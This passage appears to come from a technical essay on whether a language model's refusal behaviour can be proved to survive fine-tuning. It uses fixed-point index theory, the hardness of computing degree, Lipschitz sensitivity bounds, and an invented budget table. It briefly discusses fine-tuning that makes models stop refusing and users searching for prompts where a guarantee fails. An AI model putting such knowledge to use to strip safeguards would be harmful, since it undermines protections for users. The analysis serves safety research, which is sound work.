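Pahl's general formula counts the terms that remain after such eliminations. It applies to isolated equilibria in which every player uses every strategy. If the matrix's rank is at most one below full, the index is −1, 0 or +1, and it is nonzero exactly when the equilibrium survives all sufficiently small payoff changes. If the rank is lower, the index can take other values, and Pahl proves that every integer is the index of some such equilibrium in a three-player game.

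Network layers are rarely polynomial, but Pahl builds on a formula by Eisenbud and Levine that also covers smooth maps, so a similar calculation might work for a network. But it would rarely support a useful guarantee, because where the determinant is zero, the map barely moves nearby states in at least one direction, which leaves little margin.

### Subdividing the boundary

Without a known equilibrium or a successful local test, one can compute the index from the map's values on the boundary of U. The usual method divides the boundary into cells so small that, within each one, at least one coordinate of z − f(z) keeps the same sign. The pattern of signs across the cells then determines the index.

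Boult and Sikorski (1986), in *Complexity of Computing Topological Degree of Lipschitz Functions in N Dimensions*, calculated how many evaluations this takes on a cube with sides of length 1. Let K be the largest factor by which z − f(z) can stretch a distance. Any method that relies only on K, m and sampled values needs roughly

2n(K/8m)ⁿ⁻¹

evaluations in the worst case. With fewer, two functions can agree at every sampled point although one has degree +1 or −1 and the other has degree 0. If K/8m is 10, the formula gives the number of boundary cells in a cube with ten cells along each edge:

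| Dimensions | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 600 |
| 5 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,280 (one token's state in the Attractor Model) | about 10¹²⁸² |

A method that also uses the map's formula can do better. Franek and Ratschan's program divides the boundary only where interval arithmetic has not yet determined a sign, and it usually finished in reasonable time in up to ten dimensions. For one test function, it needed 832 boxes in five dimensions and 109,568 in ten. The running time rose from 0.09 seconds in six dimensions to 5.6 seconds in eight, about eightfold for each added dimension. At that rate, a computer a million times faster could handle only six or seven more dimensions in the same time. When the region contained no solution, the program finished almost immediately, even in a thousand dimensions, so it is much better at showing that a region contains no equilibrium than at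 confirming that an equilibrium there will survive.

A fast algorithm that computes the degree of every map is unlikely to exist. *On hardness of computing analytic Brouwer degree* (Chakraborty, 2023) shows that a fast randomized algorithm that was correct for even a good fraction of polynomial maps on complex spaces would also make it easy to solve a large class of counting problems that computer scientists believe are hard. There could still be a fast method for some special class of networks.

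The index also gives little help in finding the equilibrium. For a continuous function of one variable, bisection finds a zero by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half where the sign changes. Boult and Sikorski (1984), in *Can We Approximate Zeros of Functions with Non-zero Topological Degree?*, show that no comparable method works for every smooth function of two variables.

### Can an algorithm decide whether an equilibrium survives?

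Computing an index and a margin gives a sufficient condition for survival. One could instead ask for an exact answer to whether every change of size at most α leaves an equilibrium. Franek and Krčál (2014), in *Robust Satisfiability of Systems of Equations*, study this question for n equations on a domain K made of simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional versions). The functions are linear on each simplex, but the changes may be any continuous ones. The answer depends on n and on the dimension of K:

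- If dim K is at most 2n − 3, or if n is 1 or 2, an algorithm can decide the question. Its running time is polynomial for each fixed n.
- If n is even, an algorithm exists whatever the dimension of K, but Franek and Krčál give no general limit on its running time.
- If n is odd and above 2, no algorithm works for all domains of dimension 2n − 2 or more.

In the undecidable case, no algorithm can reliably estimate, even roughly, the robustness, which is the largest change that always leaves a solution. If the only allowed answers are "the robustness is above 0" and "the robustness is below 1", no algorithm can always give a correct one. The proof uses domains with complicated shapes, and Franek and Krčál leave open whether the result also holds for boxes.

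The fixed-point problem is decidable when n is 3 or more, because z − f(z) = 0 has as many unknowns as equations, so dim K = n, which is then at most 2n − 3. The degree is also a complete test if applied to the right regions. Take the states that f moves by at most α, and suppose none of them lies on the boundary of U. An equilibrium survives every change of size α exactly when at least one connected piece of this set has a nonzero index. For the cubic map, the interval from 0.1 to 0.6 has index 0, but for α = 0.03 it contains separate pieces with indices +1 and −1, so an equilibrium survives in each. Conversely, *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (2013) shows that if a region has degree zero, one can remove all its solutions by changing the function only inside it.

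Decidability does not make the computation practical. The algorithm's input includes the function's value at every corner of every simplex, and a grid with ten cells along each of n axes has 11ⁿ corners. Franek, Krčál and Wagner (*Solving Equations and Optimization Problems with Uncertainty*, 2016) wrote a program that uses these values and a limit on how much the function varies within each simplex. They tested it on random functions with four- and five-dimensional domains. The test that needs the least computation, which reduces to the degree when there are as many equations as unknowns, found every solution that the program detected.

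### Bounding the sensitivity

The remaining number is S. Most research on such bounds concerns changes to a network's input. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L and the top score leads by a gap g, no input change shorter than g/(L√2) can alter the decision. The inequality for fine-tuning is of the same kind, with the margin in place of the gap and the parameters in place of the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks with such guarantees. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but usually one that is far too large. If 48 layers each have a constant of 1.5, the product is about 280 million. Engineers therefore often build each layer to have a constant of at most 1.

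Transformers are harder to bound because of attention, the operation through which tokens use information from one another. Suppose a token with state s attends to two tokens with states R and −R, and weights them according to the products sR and −sR. The output is R·tanh(sR), whose slope at s = 0 is R², so the slope has no upper limit if R can be any size. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) credits Kim and colleagues with proving in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. It does have a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, which grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Such a constant exists in practice because real inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, but it may be too large to use.

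Bounds on the effect of the parameters also tend to explode with depth. For a basic feedforward network, *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) shows that changing every parameter by at most ε changes the output by at most

6A(B(N + 1))²ᴸ⁺¹ε,

where A limits the inputs, B limits the parameters, N is the width and L the depth. With A = B = 1, N = 1,000 and L = 2, the factor is about 6 × 10¹⁵. A margin of 0.05 would then cover parameter changes of up to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸, far smaller than the rounding errors of ordinary training.

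Treating each parameter separately can give much better results. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) bounds the change in output by a weighted sum of the individual parameter changes, with weights between 0 and 2, but only for a small network built for a proof, with inputs between 0 and 1. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest weight change that can flip a prediction, and criticizes an earlier bound for assuming the worst case in every layer. For an ordinary Transformer, a certificate of this kind could protect the first token of a refusal without needing an equilibrium or an index.

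Checking exactly whether fine-tuning can make a network unsafe is intractable in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) covers the problem of deciding whether any parameters within given ranges put a network into an unsafe state. A network without nonlinear activations is easy to check if its parameters are fixed and only the input varies, because each unknown is multiplied by a constant. If the parameters also vary, unknowns are multiplied together, as in w₂w₁x. Wurm proves that the problem is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even when each parameter can move only within a very narrow range. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may be easier to check, but there is no general shortcut for checking all fine-tuning runs that change each parameter only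 slightly.

### A budget with invented numbers

Suppose that developers plan 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00001 and limit the length of every gradient to 1. The parameters can then move by at most 0.01. The other numbers in this example are also invented:

| Quantity | Estimated from samples | Proved for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary margin m | 0.2 | 0.05 |
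| Sensitivity S | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Size of the update ‖Δθ‖ | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| S‖Δθ‖ | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Steps allowed | just under 4,000 | none |

The estimates suggest that the run is safe and uses only a quarter of the margin, but the proved bounds would not allow even one step. The true sensitivity could be close to 5, in which case the equilibrium would survive, but the developers could not prove that it would. The sampled numbers don't guarantee survival either, because the sample may miss the worst boundary state or the worst direction of change. As a measure of safety, VISAGE has the same weakness.

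Better bounds would narrow the gap between the two columns. Developers could also build the model with a small S from the start, just as engineers already limit sensitivity to inputs, but this may reduce performance.

### Drawing the aligned region

Computation alone cannot determine which internal states count as aligned, because people judge text and the elements of U are long lists of numbers. A linear probe for harmful requests would provide a precise boundary, but Cao and colleagues' probes still detected such requests in models that had stopped refusing them. It would be better to define A as the set of all states from which a refusing token gets the highest score. This definition covers only one token, however, and developers would have to freeze the output layers or reserve part of the margin for changes to them.

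Even then, U cannot be all of A. In the example tanh(2z + x), where a negative state means refusal, the natural boundary is z = 0. At x = 0 that state is a fixed point, so the margin is zero. For a state with a thousand dimensions, developers would have to find a surface inside A on which the map moves every state far enough.

Even a flawless calculation would not correct a mistake in which states developers include in A. If they mistakenly include states that lead to subtly harmful advice, the theorem may guarantee the survival of an equilibrium that leads to such advice. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, where a certificate for a wrong answer proves only that nearby inputs get the same wrong answer.

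### Covering every prompt

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, each with its own map. Adding just the word "not" to a request may change the map by more than the margin.

The theorem also implies that a model cannot have a positive margin for every possible input if it refuses some requests and answers others in the following way. Let U be a region of refusing states. Suppose that the index on U is +1 for a harmful request, and that a harmless request of the same length has no fixed point in U, so its index is 0. The model receives both requests as lists of numbers, and one list can be changed continuously into the other. The index changes along the way, so some input between them must put a fixed point on the boundary of U, where the margin is zero. Real prompts are separate points and may all miss the inputs with zero margin, but borderline requests, such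 as a question about the lethal dose of a medicine, probably come close.

The problem remains if we use the training map instead. Its aligned region is a set of parameters, and showing that this set is aligned would require establishing how every model in it responds to every prompt.

Developers could instead make a weaker, statistical claim. If they draw 1,000 prompts at random and the inequality holds for all of them, they can be 95% confident that it fails for less than about 0.3% of prompts from the same source. That rate would still allow nearly 3,000 failures in a million requests, and the claim offers no protection against a user who searches for prompts where the inequality fails.
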